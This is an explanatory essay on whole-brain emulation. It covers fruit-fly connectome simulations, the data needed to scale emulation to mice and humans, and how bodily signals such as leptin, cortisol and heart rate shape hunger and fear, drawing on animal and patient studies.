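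So the wiring helps select what the fly does and where it turns, while the trained controllers supply the gait. The 2024 model had already linked sugar to feeding and dust to grooming without a body. The new part was the connection to the body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had not released that part and had published code only for the earlier brain model. The critique *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* adds that a NeuroMechFly demonstration with no connectome had shown remarkably similar behaviour.

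Eon says that the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that "embodied model" might be a better name (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington group posted a paper. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) shows directly that a realistic gait proves little. The group connected the worm's 302-neuron connectome to a virtual fly. They fed signals from the fly's 148 body sensors into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and an artificial neural network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs.

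They trained only this last network, the decoder, using deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to raise a score. Here the score measured how closely the joint movements matched those of real flies. The virtual body walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs and a fly's legs have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total.

Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have done equally well, because all the learning happened in the decoder. They infer this from the design and do not report testing one, but the inference is persuasive.

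The same criticism may apply to Eon. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if someone connected it to the body in Eon's way. The Transmitter reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand. If Eon's description is right, the criticism applies fully to the walking but less to the decision to stop and groom. Running the embodied fly with scrambled wiring would help settle this. Shiu and colleagues tested scrambled wiring for feeding in 2024, but Eon's account includes no such test.

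### Adding the nerve cord

FlyWire covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs. This is one reason Eon needed substitute controllers. Janelia Research Campus's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) presented a map of both parts in a single male, with about 166,700 neurons. The wider release came in September 2026, and Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (2026) announced it for Google, a partner in the project.

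People soon posted videos of the male fly's brain playing the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*, in which the player slices blocks in time to music. Mineault looked for the source code behind such demonstrations and concluded that most of those he could check did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had been trained on one song, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or changed its connection strengths, and Mineault considers the connectome irrelevant in these cases.

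A little algebra shows why. Suppose a controller's output at time t is a weighted sum of the activity of N neurons:

y(t) = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + w_N x_N(t)

A song that requires T successive outputs gives T equations in N unknown weights. If N is at least T and the activity patterns at those T moments are linearly independent, some set of weights produces the required sequence exactly, whatever the sequence is and however the neurons are connected. A new song is therefore a much better test, because it applies the old weights to activity that was not used to choose them.

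With the nerve cord included, modellers can at least try to replace the trained controllers with real circuits. A separate map suggests these circuits matter a great deal. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, found that motor neurons, hormone-releasing cells and the neurons that supply the internal organs receive most of their influence from sensors in the same part of the body. Weaker long-range connections link these local loops. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior new embodied connectome reveals*, the neuroscientist Devineni describes the long-range signals as "gentle nudges".

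These estimates of influence are based on anatomy, and the measurements in the worm give reason to treat them with caution. If they are roughly right, much of the control of a leg runs through the leg itself. A model that includes only the brain, or whose body has the wrong sensors, would leave these loops open or close them incorrectly.

### No hunger, learning or past

Without outside stimulation, the 2024 fly brain simulation does nothing. It never becomes restless or goes looking for food. It also responds to sugar the same way whether the fly has just eaten or has starved for a day.

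A programmer could partly imitate a hungry fly by making the sugar-sensing neurons fire faster, because Shiu's group had previously found that hunger acts mainly on these neurons and on a few of the cells they connect to. But the programmer would be deciding when the fly was hungry. For the fly to become hungry by not eating, the model would need both a store of nutrients that runs down and signals to the brain that vary with the amount left.

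Eon says its fly largely lacks arousal, mating state, hormonal changes, plasticity (lasting changes in synapses) and learning. These gaps limit anything like fear. In Eon's brain model, an approaching dark object activates neurons that trigger escape, but the team has not yet connected those neurons to the body. Even with that connection, a near miss would not make the fly warier the next day, and the fly could not learn that a particular smell comes before a shock.

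The models also reveal little about individual animals. Shiu's team built their model from the brain of one fly, which had to die for the scan, and tested it on others. Their success shows that the model captures some behaviour typical of the species, but not whether it would reproduce any habit peculiar to the scanned fly. In worms, up to 40 or 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between animals of the same age, and researchers don't yet know how much this matters for a simulation. If a fly's experience had changed the strength of a synapse but not the number of contacts, the fly model would not include that change.

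The fly results are fairly good evidence that wiring determines some fast, inborn responses. But nobody has yet given the simulated flies the internal states that would make them want food at one time and ignore it at another, so the results are not evidence about motivation. This limits what we can learn from them about copying a person.

### From flies to mice and people

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years of its fly announcement. Wissner-Gross, quoted in Futurism, wrote that the question for the mouse is "one of scale, not of kind". The scale is daunting, since a mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. But the brains also differ in kind. Mineault notes that brains vary little from fly to fly and that their wiring largely drives their function, whereas learning drives much of the function of the mammalian cortex. A method that ignores individual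 synapse strengths may therefore work much less well in a mouse.

The table gives Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for the data. The storage figures are for images with points 10 nanometres across, fine enough to trace synapses.

| | Neurons | Storage for the images | Largest volume imaged at synaptic detail | Recording of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | 4–12 terabytes (whole body) | Whole animal | About half the neurons |
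| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million terabytes | 1 mm³ (0.2% of the brain) | About 1 million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | 2–2.8 billion terabytes | 1 mm³ (0.00007% of the brain) | Very small regions, in clinical settings |

Compression can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128, but a human brain would still require about 16 to 22 million terabytes. Tracing the neurons is another bottleneck. In the human sample, people had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells. Recent work on zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace because they are larger and more complex. However, better software is quickly lowering the cost, and fixed tissue can be stored until microscopes image it.

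Recording a living brain is harder because the brain has to survive the procedure. Brain scanners such as fMRI work from outside the skull but cannot distinguish single neurons. Electrodes can detect individual spikes, but only from hundreds or a few thousand cells close to where a surgeon inserts them. Methods that use light can record many more cells and work best in zebrafish larvae, which are transparent. In mammals, researchers usually have to add a gene for a fluorescent protein and open a window in the skull, and scattered light hides most of the deeper tissue. Nobody could do this across a healthy person's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that physical limits may cap how many cells anyone can record at once, even in animals.

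More recordings would improve predictions even for the worm. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and predicted activity for up to about 20 seconds. From the rate of improvement, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Researchers can pool recordings from different worms because the animals are so alike. Pooling recordings from thousands of people would produce a model of an average person, which would be little use for copying a particular one.

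Scientists hope to learn how to infer a neuron's function from its connections and molecules by studying small animals, whose brains they can record and then map. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes a preliminary dataset that combines activity and structure from the same larval zebrafish. Nobody knows yet how well rules learned from a fish larva would apply to an adult human brain, where decades of learning have altered the synapses.

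## How the body produces drives

The simulated flies never get hungry because they have no energy stores to deplete. In a living animal, hunger starts outside the brain, with changes in the gut, blood and fat stores that lead the animal to work harder for food. A brain scan would capture only part of the process that links those changes to the behavior.

### From an energy shortage to a motive

Homeostasis keeps each inner variable, such as blood sugar or water, near a level that physiologists call its set point. Because an animal burns energy even when it isn't eating, its energy level keeps drifting below the set point.

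Information about this drift reaches the brain partly through nerves. Kadambi and colleagues describe how chemical and mechanical sensors in the organs send signals up the spinal cord and the vagus nerve to the brainstem. From there the signals reach the insula and the anterior cingulate, areas of cortex that help to map the body's condition. Signals also travel back to the organs and help correct the imbalance. (The same system tracks the heartbeat, which matters for anxiety.)

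The rest of the information arrives in the blood. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) lists three of the hormones that carry it. Fat cells release leptin, so its level reflects how much fat the body has stored. Insulin reflects the supply of carbohydrate, and ghrelin rises with hunger.

These hormones act on the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. Some of its neurons release two peptides, NPY and AgRP, that increase eating, while others produce peptides that reduce it. According to *Syndromic and Monogenic Obesity*, a review of inherited forms of obesity, leptin inhibits the first group of neurons and activates the second. When fat stores shrink, leptin levels fall and the drive to eat increases.

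A hungry animal with no food in front of it has to search, and to search well it has to learn which actions lead to food. The hypothalamus therefore also influences the brain's reward system. Some of its neurons release a peptide called orexin, which excites dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Many neuroscientists think that these dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an action brought and the reward the animal expected, and that this difference drives learning. The dopamine neurons also have receptors for leptin and insulin, which make them less active, and for ghrelin, which makes them more active. The same mouthful can therefore reinforce an action more strongly in a hungry animal than in a full one.

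### People born without leptin

A few people inherit two faulty copies of the leptin gene and produce no working leptin. They are the closest medical example of a human brain with one bodily signal missing. *Genetic strategies to understand physiological pathways regulating body weight* describes babies with this condition who start at a normal weight but gain weight rapidly within months. They have an intense drive to eat and look for food again soon after a meal. They have a lot of body fat, but without leptin the hypothalamus responds as if they had almost none.

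In obesity that originates in the hypothalamus, overeating seems to account for most of the weight gain. *Hypothalamic obesity*, a review, notes that researchers have not found a measurable change in patients' resting metabolic rate, although patients may also burn fat less well.

Injections of leptin largely reverse the condition. *When Leptin Is Not There* reports on three adults from one Turkish family who lost 60, 76 and 48 kg in 18 months of treatment. The man among them also went through puberty, which the lack of leptin had delayed.

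Brain scans suggest that leptin changes how much these patients value food. *The Use of Functional MRI to Study Appetite Control in the CNS* describes two patients who looked at pictures of food while a scanner measured activity in parts of the brain's reward system. Before leptin treatment, the activity rose with how much they liked the pictured food, whether or not they had just eaten. After treatment, it did so only when they had been fasting. This would be expected if leptin makes the value of food depend on the body's need for it.

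Experiments on rodents give better evidence of cause than the scans of only two patients, which showed just a correlation. When researchers reduced the number of leptin receptors in the midbrain region that contains the dopamine neurons, the animals ate more and became more sensitive to very tasty food.

A simulated human brain could be stuck with bodily wants even without a body, depending on how the programmers handle hormones. If the model includes leptin receptors but no leptin, the copy may be insatiable, like an untreated patient with leptin deficiency. If the programmers instead freeze every hormone's effect at its level during the scan, the copy may stay exactly as hungry as the person was at that moment, however much it "eats".

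Supplying an average amount of leptin might not be enough either. *Precision Pharmacotherapy for Childhood Obesity* explains that most people with obesity have high leptin, and that extra leptin generally does not help them because their bodies have become resistant to it. If a copy inherited this resistance but received a lean person's level of leptin, it would probably be hungrier than the original. The modeller needs to know both the hormone's level and how strongly the brain responds to it.

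### Drive as a distance

Keramati and Gutkin expressed this account of motivation mathematically, using reinforcement learning, the theory of how an animal or program learns from reward. That theory usually takes the reward as given and doesn't explain why food is rewarding. In their model, an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its set points.

Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the current levels of the inner variables, and s₁, s₂ and so on their set points. The drive D is a measure of the total distance between them:

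D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how steeply drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. The reward r from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single variable is the squared distance from its set point. Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a portion of food adds 2.

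| Energy before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same portion is worth five times as much at level 4 as at level 8, and eating it at level 10 is a penalty, even though the food and the wiring are unchanged. A simulation that stored one fixed value for each kind of food could match the person at one level of hunger but would be wrong at the others.

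Needs also interact. If the animal at level 4 is also 6 units short of water, the same formula gives a drive of about 50.9 before eating and 39.4 after, so the food is worth 11.5 instead of 20. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar effects in real animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reducing the appetite for phosphorus. A simulation should therefore let hunger, thirst and fatigue affect one another instead of modelling them independently.

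The model also produces a kind of caution. At level 4, a guaranteed portion of 2 gives a reward of 20. A coin toss between a portion of 4 and nothing provides the same amount of food on average, but its average reward is only 16, because the first units of food earn more reward than later ones. An agent that follows the model takes the safe option when it is below its set point. This caution is about running short of food and is much narrower than a general fear of harm.

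Does an agent that pursues this reward actually keep its body stable? Keramati and Gutkin prove that it does, provided that it gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Suppose that each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous one's, where γ is less than 1, and that the agent eventually reaches its set points. Then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the agent can increase the total reward only by reducing the drives that follow, especially the earliest ones. If γ were exactly 1, the last term would vanish and every route to the set point would earn the same total reward, including one on which the agent nearly starved first.

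Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that the model does not cover rewards with no matching bodily variable, such as company or novelty, so it leaves out much of what people want. It also assumes fixed set points, whereas real ones may shift with experience. Later researchers have applied the model to other needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, for example, uses it to explain why dopamine responses to salt depend on whether an animal lacks salt. But the model is still a hypothesis about what the brain computes, and the brain could produce similar behaviour with a different formula.

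### Taste and anticipation

Experiments on animals suggest that reward involves more than refilling a store, and that resetting a simulated person's energy variable would end their hunger without providing the reward of a meal. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water. A new key then delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other. Only the first group learned to peck the new key. In a related test, animals stopped seeking water after the same total amount whichever way it arrived, so water delivered to the stomach relieved their thirst even though it didn't teach them to seek it.

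Keramati and Gutkin explain this by proposing that the brain estimates the benefit of food or water from its taste and feel in the mouth, long before digestion. The estimate can be wrong, as with saccharin, which is rewarding although it contains no energy. To model overeating, they add a bonus T to the reward from very tasty food. With T = 6 in the earlier example, a portion at level 10 is worth −4 + 6 = 2, so the agent keeps eating after it has had enough, as if its set point were 11.5.

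Animals also learn to act before a need appears. Alcohol lowers body temperature. In another experiment, animals received alcohol every day after a distinctive signal. Over eight days the temperature drop gradually disappeared, because the animals had learned to warm up when the signal came. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal.

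A good scan should capture the results of such learning, because the brain stores them, so a copied person might still look forward to lunch at noon. But if lunch had no taste, or if eating it had no effect on a simulated body, the expectation would go unmet every day. A copy that could still learn would presumably stop looking forward to lunch, and its motives would drift from the original's even if the scan had been perfect.

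### Can a brain run without a body?

Philosophers have long imagined a brain that scientists keep alive in a vat while a supercomputer sends its nerves the impulses they would normally receive. The brain is supposed not to notice the difference. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) asked in *Embodiment or Envatment?* what such a vat would have to do.

The vat would first have to keep the brain alive. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of the energy the body gets from oxygen, and its activity changes where blood is needed from moment to moment. A steady supply of nutrients would not be enough, so it would need something like blood vessels that respond to the neurons around them.

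The vat would also need to replace the organs that the brain controls. When the brain needs more sugar, it can make the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline, which raise blood sugar. Cortisol then acts on receptors in the brain to regulate its own release. The senses work in loops too, since what the eye sees depends on where the brain has just pointed it. Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that any working vat would have to be a "surrogate body" that both regulates the brain and responds to it. They call this a null hypothesis, the assumption to start from until someone shows otherwise.

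This argument is strong for living brains, but some of it does not apply to simulated ones. A simulated neuron cannot suffocate or accumulate waste, so the programmer can leave out circulation and assume that there is always enough oxygen. The argument about loops still applies, because hormone levels depend on what the brain has just done. Programmers therefore could not record a person's hormones for a week and play them back to the copy. If the copy had a fright when the original had been calm, the recording would supply the wrong amount of cortisol.

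The usual reply is that a simulated body can close these loops. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the link between a brain model and a virtual body to a cochlear implant, which converts sound into signals that the brain can use. This reply is compatible with most of what Cosmelli and Thompson say about function, because a detailed enough virtual body would be a surrogate body. They doubt that a supercomputer could serve as one by stimulating nerve endings, but because the task is so complex. They also claim that consciousness belongs to the whole living system, not to the brain alone, and a virtual body would not settle whether that is true.

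Building the virtual body could be harder than it sounds. In *To WBE or Not To WBE*, Wolven, a science-fiction writer who describes himself as a layman, considers the suggestion that programmers could just add a "hunger app" to a brain emulation. He objects that hunger, unlike the battery gauge on a phone, depends on blood sugar, temperature, the gut and other things that affect one another, and that the simulated body has to vary in ways that fit its simulated surroundings. He concludes that the project needs new scientific knowledge more than faster computers. This seems right, because the reward formula takes one line to program, but nobody can yet determine the set points and sensitivities for a particular person.

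Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate that a body would take little computing power to simulate may also be too optimistic. Cosmelli and Thompson cite a series of models of the feeding muscles of *Aplysia*, a sea slug. How these muscles respond to a nerve signal depends on their recent activity, and the modellers concluded that the muscles and the chemicals acting on them can be as complex as the nervous system that controls them. The comparison may not hold for people, whose brains are vastly larger, but it is a reason not to treat the body as simple.

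### How good the body must be

A very strict standard would require the person's own body. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites a footnote in which Sandberg and Bostrom define a successful simulation of an embodied nervous system as one that, given the present state of brain and body, predicts their state at every later time to within a fixed margin of error. A copy in somebody else's body would fail at once, but we could infer little about its motives from that, since a person with a new hip would also fail.

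Zanichelli and colleagues set out the case for a generic body. On this view, a person's identity depends on long-term memory and personality, which the brain stores, while moods and the effects of hormones are passing states. People remain themselves after losing limbs or organs, or after receiving artificial replacements for parts of the ear or eye. The brain also contains orderly maps of the senses and muscles, where a substitute body could be connected. That body would only need to provide working feedback, and the brain would adapt to the rest.

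Adapting to a new body requires a brain model that can learn. When Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing power that emulations need, their example models left out long-term changes in synapses. Such a model could not form new memories, so it probably could not adapt either.

Zanichelli and colleagues also set out the opposing case. People tune their movements to their limb length, weight distribution and muscle properties, and some of this tuning is in the spinal cord. Those skills might be useless in a different body. Hormones and the products of metabolism also act on the brain continuously, so a person's usual temperament and drives may depend on their particular chemistry. Stapleton, in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, claims more generally that at least some details of our physiology matter fundamentally to cognition.

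The generic case is convincing for memory and identity but much weaker for motivation. A patient who starts taking leptin is still the same person, with the same memories, but wants food much less. Hormonal influences can also be long-lasting. Untreated leptin deficiency lasts for life and would look to others like a personality trait.

But the same patients also show that a substitute does not have to copy the original exactly. They inject laboratory-made leptin in amounts that depend on the prescribed dose instead of their body fat, and it still restores fairly normal hunger. Their other hormones and their nerves continue to respond to each meal, which probably helps, so this doesn't show that a copy could work with constant levels of everything. Doctors also have to adjust the dose. *When Leptin Is Not There* describes one patient who gained weight several times during treatment, which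 a change of dose controlled.

A sensible approach would be to start with a generic body and adjust the parts that affect motivation most. The copy could probably use standard limbs if it had time to practise with them. Hormones would need more care. Blood tests before the scan could provide the person's typical levels of many hormones, but the brain's sensitivity to each one is harder to measure because it depends on receptors and other molecules that current brain maps mostly miss. Modellers could estimate this sensitivity by recording how the living person responds to a skipped meal or a large one, and adjusting the copy until it responds the same way.

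## How fear is produced in brain and body

Fear usually starts with something outside the body, such as a dog running towards you, and the body reacts within a second or two. The brain then receives signals about that reaction, which may strengthen the fear. Hunger builds up more slowly, over hours, as the body uses its stored energy.

### From the eye to the adrenal glands

When someone sees the dog, signals from the eyes pass to the thalamus, a relay station near the centre of the brain. Two routes lead from there to the amygdala, an almond-shaped cluster of cells on each side of the brain that helps to detect danger. *Wired to Connect* quotes Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist at New York University, describing them. The "low road" runs directly from the thalamus to the amygdala and is fast, but it carries only a crude picture, so a person may jump at a garden hose that looks like a snake.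 The "high road" goes through the cortex and is slower, but it identifies the object better. Much of the evidence for the low road comes from rats listening to sounds, and researchers still disagree about how much it contributes to human vision.

*Coming to terms with fear* (LeDoux, 2014) describes the next steps. The amygdala receives the signals in its lateral nucleus and passes them to its central nucleus, whose output triggers defensive behaviour such as freezing and changes heart rate, blood pressure and breathing. The circuit can also learn to respond to a new stimulus. If a rat hears a tone together with a mild shock, the tone weakly activates cells in the lateral nucleus and the shock strongly activates the same cells. This strengthens the synapses that carry the tone signal, and afterwards the tone alone makes the rat freeze.

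The central nucleus acts through the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the stalk between brain and spinal cord that controls breathing and heartbeat. *Identification of a novel perifornical-hypothalamic-area-projecting serotonergic system that inhibits innate panic* describes an experiment in which researchers made neurons in one small part of the rat hypothalamus sensitive to light and switched them on. The rats' heart rate and blood pressure rose, their eyes bulged, and they stayed still for long periods and then ran. Activity in this area is therefore enough to start much of an escape response without a predator. About 62% of the cells that took up the experimenters' label also contained orexin, the peptide that excites dopamine neurons in hungry animals, so a modeller can't treat orexin as simply a hunger signal.

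The response then spreads through the body. Sympathetic nerves, which prepare the organs for exertion, speed up the heart and make the adrenal glands release adrenaline. *Role of the Amygdala in the Complex Relationship Between Sleep and Anxiety* also lists higher blood pressure and the release of corticosteroids, the family of hormones that includes cortisol. Sensors in the arteries and lungs detect these changes and send signals to the brainstem, which go on to the insula, as hunger signals do. Adrenaline barely enters the brain, so it affects fear mostly through its effects on the organs.

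Nerves can change the heart rate within a beat or two, but cortisol takes minutes to rise and stays high after the danger has gone. If a simulation's cortisol dropped as soon as the danger passed, the copy might calm down sooner than the original person would.

### Threat responses and felt fear

Some of this can happen in a person who does not feel afraid. LeDoux separates the threat response from fear in the everyday sense, the conscious feeling of being afraid. He now thinks he and others were wrong to call the amygdala's circuit the "fear system".

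Studies of brain damage support the distinction. People with damage to the hippocampus, a region that conscious memory depends on, still react to a signal that came with shocks but don't remember the training. People with damage to the amygdala remember the training but don't react. Healthy people show bodily reactions to threatening pictures that appear too briefly to notice, and they report no particular feeling even when asked to look for one. Some people blinded by damage to the visual cortex also react to threats they can't consciously see.

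These results show that a threat response can occur without felt fear, but not that someone could have a full-strength response, with a pounding heart and shaking hands, and still feel calm. The pictures must be very brief or faint to escape notice, and LeDoux acknowledges that people sometimes learn less from them.

LeDoux (2022) proposes in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* that the senses send information about a threat along two paths. One leads to the amygdala and controls the body's reaction, while the other leads to the cortex, which assembles the conscious feeling of fear. On this view, when a person sees a threatening dog, the sight causes both the freezing and the feeling, so the feeling isn't what makes them freeze. It can still influence what they do later, such as which way they walk home.

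Other researchers define fear differently. Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear* includes a definition of fear as the brain constructing defensive actions for survival. By that definition, an emulated mouse that prepared to flee from an emulated cat would be afraid. By LeDoux's definition, the mouse would have shown a threat response, and whether it felt anything would be a separate question.

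### A woman without a working amygdala

The rare Urbach-Wiethe disease has badly damaged both amygdalae of a woman whom researchers call S.M. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011), in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, describe their attempts to frighten her.

S.M. had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders. In a pet shop, however, she held a snake for over three minutes, touched its tongue, and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept telling her they could bite. She also tried to touch a tarantula. When the researchers asked why, she said she was curious.

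In a haunted house, she led a group of strangers through the dark, laughed at the actors who jumped out, and poked one of them in the head. She rated her fear at 0 throughout but was very excited, which she compared to the feeling of riding a rollercoaster. Frightening film clips also caused her little fear, though other clips made her feel disgust, anger, sadness or happiness. She remarked that most people would find the frightening clips scary, so her lack of fear was not just a failure to understand what fear is.

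Outside the laboratory, people have threatened her with a knife and a gun, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. She recalled being upset and angry about such events, but not afraid. Feinstein and colleagues think her difficulty noticing threats and learning to avoid them has probably put her in danger more often, although she also lives in a poor, high-crime area.

S.M.'s condition has been explained as a disconnection. Her cortex can recognise a snake, and her hypothalamus and brainstem can produce a fear response, but her damaged amygdala no longer connects the two. A brain emulation with an accurate cortex and brainstem could have the same fault if the modellers got the amygdala wrong. Like S.M., it might say that it hated snakes and then pick one up. Someone who tested the emulation only by talking to it would not notice the problem.

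This evidence comes from one person, S.M., and the team didn't record her heart rate or sweating on these outings. Her disease also began early in life, so her brain may have developed differently from that of someone who lost the amygdala as an adult. But *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* reports less anxious behaviour in twins with the same disease than in 17 healthy women, in a test that set an attractive goal against a threat.

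### Panic from inside the body

Feinstein's team had predicted that S.M. might still fear threats from inside her body, because these probably reach the brainstem without going through the amygdala. In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (2013), Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues tested this on S.M. and two other women with amygdala damage. Each woman took a deep breath of gas containing 35% carbon dioxide, which can cause a brief feeling of suffocation.

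All three women panicked. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that S.M. was fearless while the doctors prepared her but cried for help within seconds of breathing the gas. The women gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. Afterwards they said the sensations were completely new. They may have used the word "panic" differently from other people, although the British Psychological Society notes that S.M. refers to fear appropriately in conversation.

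The senior author, John Wemmie, had expected the women to stay calm, because his research on mice had shown that the amygdala itself can detect carbon dioxide. But the brainstem detects it too. *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress* estimates that amygdala cells are about ten times less sensitive to the gas than cells in the brainstem nucleus that does most of the sensing for breathing. There is also some evidence of separate routes in people without brain damage. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* concludes that carbon dioxide can cause anxious feelings and bodily arousal without the defensive behaviour that the amygdala coordinates.

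Only 3 of 12 healthy participants panicked, which led the researchers to suggest that an intact amygdala may normally restrain panic. Six of the 15 people in the experiment panicked. If amygdala damage made no difference, the chance that all three patients would be among those six is

(6 × 5 × 4) / (15 × 14 × 13) ≈ 0.044

or about 4%. This is suggestive but fragile. If one of the patients had stayed calm, the chance of getting at least two patients among the five who panicked would have been 24%.

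Before they breathed the gas, many healthy participants began to sweat and their hearts sped up, but the patients showed no such signs. Time's *How to Terrify the Fearless* reports that the patients still showed less anticipation than the others, or none, before a second session, when they knew what the gas would do. A copy with the same fault might panic in a smoke-filled room and then walk back in without hesitating.

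Carbon dioxide acts on the brain directly as well as on sensors in the airways and arteries, so the gas experiment doesn't show that the panic came from the body. Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, therefore gave isoproterenol to two of the same patients, the identical twins B.G. and A.M. This drug resembles adrenaline and acts on the body outside the brain. Both twins became anxious after the highest dose but not after salt water. B.G. panicked and rated her breathlessness at 10 out of 10. A.M. felt her heart pound but no breathlessness, and she didn't panic.

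In the same experiment, 4 of 15 healthy women panicked, so a panic attack in one of the two twins is weak support for the idea that the amygdala restrains panic. The healthy women were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with the twins' 39. In a second test, neither twin noticed the drug's effects on her heartbeat or breathing below a dose of 2 micrograms, while most healthy women noticed them from 0.5 micrograms. The amygdala may also help people notice what their bodies are doing.

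LeDoux writes that fear in a patient without an amygdala is surprising only to people who think the amygdala creates the feeling. That is fair, but S.M.'s calm with the snakes is harder for him to explain. Her cortex stored the knowledge that snakes were dangerous, but she still didn't feel afraid. His account allows for this because he also says the amygdala contributes indirectly to the feeling through its effects on the brain and body. In S.M.'s case, that contribution seems to be very large.

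In a simulation, the two routes to fear need different inputs. A virtual dog could test the route through the amygdala. But if the programmers fixed the carbon dioxide in the copy's blood at a healthy level, the copy would never panic from suffocation, even if the circuits for that panic all worked.

### Speeding up a mouse's heart

Fear makes the heart beat faster, but it is hard to test whether a faster heartbeat also causes fear, because most drugs and electrical devices that speed up the heart affect other organs or nerves too. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, avoided this problem by giving the heart muscle cells of mice a light-sensitive protein. The mice wore a vest with a lamp over the chest, and its flashes drove the heart at 900 beats a minute for half a second in every two seconds.

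The racing heartbeat alone did not seem to bother the mice. When the lamp flashed on only one side of a box, they spent as much time on that side as control mice did. On a raised maze, however, the same mice spent less time on the exposed arms than the control mice did.

In another test, thirsty mice pressed a lever for water. When every press was safe, pacing the heart made no difference. When one press in ten gave a mild shock instead of water, the control mice kept pressing at about the same rate, but the paced mice slowed down, and three of the eight did not finish. Pacing at 660 beats a minute, within the normal range for a mouse, did not make mice more anxious in the maze or in an open arena.

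A simulation that just added heart rate to fear would get this wrong, because its mice would avoid the side of the box where their hearts raced. A formula that multiplies the two would fit better. Let R be the risk that the mouse perceives, H the amount by which its heart rate exceeds normal, and k a positive constant:

caution = R × (1 + kH)

When R is zero, the heart has no effect. When R is small, a fast heartbeat can make the mouse avoid a risk it would otherwise have ignored. Hsueh and colleagues did not propose this formula, and other formulas would fit their results equally well.

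Their recordings showed that pacing the heart increased activity in the insula, among other areas. When they used light to silence the back part of the insula, all six paced mice finished the lever test with shocks, compared with one of six controls, though they still pressed more slowly than they had without shocks. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex did not help. Silencing the insula did not make mice bolder when their hearts were beating normally, so this area seems to pass on the heart's contribution to anxiety without being the source of anxiety in general.

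The results concern anxious behaviour, since a mouse can't report what it feels. The lamp also made the heart beat abnormally, by driving its lower chambers directly. This can briefly lower blood pressure, but Hsueh and colleagues doubt that this caused the anxiety, because drugs that lower blood pressure tend to be calming or have no effect. The researchers don't yet know which nerves carry the signal from heart to brain.

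If human hearts have a similar effect, a copy whose simulated heart always beat at its resting rate would behave normally in safe surroundings but somewhat too boldly in risky ones.

### People with less feedback from the body

In the 1880s, the psychologist William James argued that an emotion is the feeling of changes in the body. If he was right, people who receive fewer signals from their bodies should feel much less emotion. Several medical conditions offer a partial test.

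George Hohmann, a psychologist who had a spinal cord injury himself, published interviews with 25 men with such injuries in 1966. Many reported that their fear and anger had become weaker, especially those with injuries high in the spine, which cut off sensation from more of the body. But they were comparing their present feelings with memories from before the injury, and the injury had changed their lives in many other ways. In 1988, Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues reported that many people with spinal cord injuries still had intense emotions. The body can also still affect the brain after such an injury, because the vagus nerve runs from the organs to the brainstem without passing through the spinal cord, and hormones reach the brain in the blood.

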